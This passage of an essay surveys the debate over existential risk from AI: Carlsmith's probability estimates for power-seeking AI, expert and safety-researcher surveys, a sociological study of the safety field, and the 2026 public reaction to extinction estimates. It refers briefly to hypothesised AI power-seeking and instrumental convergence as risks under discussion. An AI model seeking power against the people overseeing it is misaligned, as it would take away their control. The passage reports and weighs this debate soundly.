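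*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, assigned probabilities to the steps of the argument. Carlsmith, who took the argument seriously enough to work on it professionally, estimated the risk at about 5% by 2070 and later raised this to more than 10%. Reviewers of the report gave estimates from far below 1% to above 77%, the highest from MIRI's Nate Soares. Kruel and Goertzel had both wanted a clear statement of the argument, and this one helped people see which steps they disagreed about but didn't bring them much closer to agreement.

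### Safety researchers since then

AI safety is now a profession with its own jobs and funders, and social scientists have begun to study it. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another because the same overlapping communities recruit people, produce knowledge and judge its value. Much of the field's money and many of its ideas came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources.

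This develops a worry Kruel had in 2010, when he noticed that nobody outside the community was checking its work. It is a reason to give less weight to agreement among safety researchers, but not to think they are wrong. People who join a field because they believe in a danger will report believing in it. The same effect may work the other way in AI research generally, since people who think the work will kill everyone are less likely to take it up.

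Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts suggests that many experts who are not worried have not examined the argument either. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the standard name for the idea behind Omohundro's drives. The people least familiar with such concepts tended to be the least concerned. This may be because people who study the arguments are persuaded by them, or because people who are already worried choose to study them. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

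Other surveys of AI researchers have had similar results. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that in a 2022 survey of 738 people from two leading machine learning conferences, 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Some people still reject even the warning, or at least the attention it gets. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* think that speculation about the distant future distracts people from the discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to workers that AI is already causing.

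The most useful survey of safety researchers that I know of is one Rob Bensinger of MIRI ran in 2021. He wrote to 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%, and the few respondents from MIRI gave much higher figures.

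Like the surveys of AI researchers in general, this one didn't ask specifically about advanced AI built without a safety theory. But anyone who put the danger of such an AI at 90% would answer 30% only if they thought the chance of anyone building it was at most one in three. I doubt many respondents believed that, so the strong claim was probably a minority view among safety researchers, concentrated at MIRI.

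Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since companies began to build highly capable agents, and opinions may have changed a lot. But the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that they haven't converged on the book's thesis. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism and has long taken the risk seriously, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had hardly updated their old arguments in response to modern machine learning or to their critics.

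In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the usual odds as 10% or 20%, and sometimes far higher. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* advises caution in comparing estimates, because people mean different things by "doom" and have different dates in mind. Odds of 10% or 20% were enough to cause a panic, but they are a warning that Goertzel could have agreed with in 2010 without giving up his project.
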